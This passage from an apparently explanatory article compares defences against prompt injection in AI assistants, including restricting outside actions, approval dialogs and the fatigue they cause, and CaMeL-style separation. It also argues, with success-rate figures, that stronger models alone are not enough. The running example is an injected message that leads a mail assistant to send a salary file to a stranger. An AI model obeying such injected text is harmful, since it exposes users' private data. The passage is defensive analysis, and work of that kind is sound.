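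| Outside actions | Sends only to trusted recipients or after approval | It can't send the file to the stranger | Other messages wait for the user |

Restricting outside actions is the only practical choice for most people. Under a strict reading of the rule, the user would also have to approve calendar entries, because adding a meeting changes something.

The developer can sometimes avoid this by changing the restrictions partway through a session. For example, an assistant could research restaurants on the open web, then permanently lose its connection before it opens the user's private calendar to find a free evening, though it couldn't book the table afterwards.

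The rule covers only the worst outcomes of prompt injection. An assistant that follows it can still give the user a false summary, and an agent without access to private data can still send spam. Meta acknowledges these limits and presents the rule as a supplement to tightly limited permissions.

### When people stop reading the dialogs

IsolateGPT and the Rule of Two both fall back on asking the user for approval, as many ordinary assistants do. In the running example, a dialog showing the salary spreadsheet and a stranger's address would stop the theft if the user read it.

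People have little reason to keep reading approval requests. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the user will see an attack about once every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests. IsolateGPT can require consent at three points in a single exchange between two extensions. Invariant Labs says that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow", and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

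This is evidence that approval fatigue exists, but it doesn't show how often people approve an attack. Wu and colleagues left the design of the dialogs for others to work out, and when they measured IsolateGPT's speed, they had the software grant every permission. Their warnings appeared on every dialog in the attack test, which is encouraging, but that test contained only attacks. If harmless requests often trigger the same warning, users will learn to ignore it.

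Asking users for approval less often would probably help most. An assistant could add meetings without asking and stop only before it sends a file to someone the user has never written to. The user would see few dialogs, and most of them would deserve attention. However, the developer has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an attacker will look for harmful actions that don't.

### Whether better models make separation unnecessary

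Given these drawbacks, a developer might prefer to wait for models that aren't vulnerable to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 browser scenarios. The developer could argue that if models keep improving, CaMeL will make them considerably less useful to prevent attacks that would rarely succeed anyway.

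Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not rule out vulnerabilities. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Opus 4.8 had also scored zero in one configuration of the browser test, but attacks against it succeeded in 5.5% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Repeated attempts are the bigger difficulty. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, would be 3% after 15 independent attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. Attempts aren't independent, because a model that has resisted one attack in a given situation is more likely to resist the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show the size of this effect.

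| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula exaggerates the effect of many retries, but a hundred attempts still raised the chance of success from 4.7% to over 50%. Attackers can also test messages in advance, because anyone can open an account and build a similar mail assistant. Once a message works, they can send only that one to real victims. If 100,000 people with such assistants received it and it worked 0.2% of the time, the attacker would collect 200 files.

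Providers can watch for attacks and train against them, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But a message that has reached 100,000 mailboxes may cause harm before the next model comes out. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Separation also reduces performance less when models are stronger. CaMeL reduced the performance of the two strongest models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested much less than that of the average model, probably because stronger models are better at writing a complete program in advance. An assistant that only summarises newsletters can reasonably rely on its model alone, but a failure rate of 0.2% is too high for one that can open salary files and write to strangers, unless some limit still holds when the model fails.
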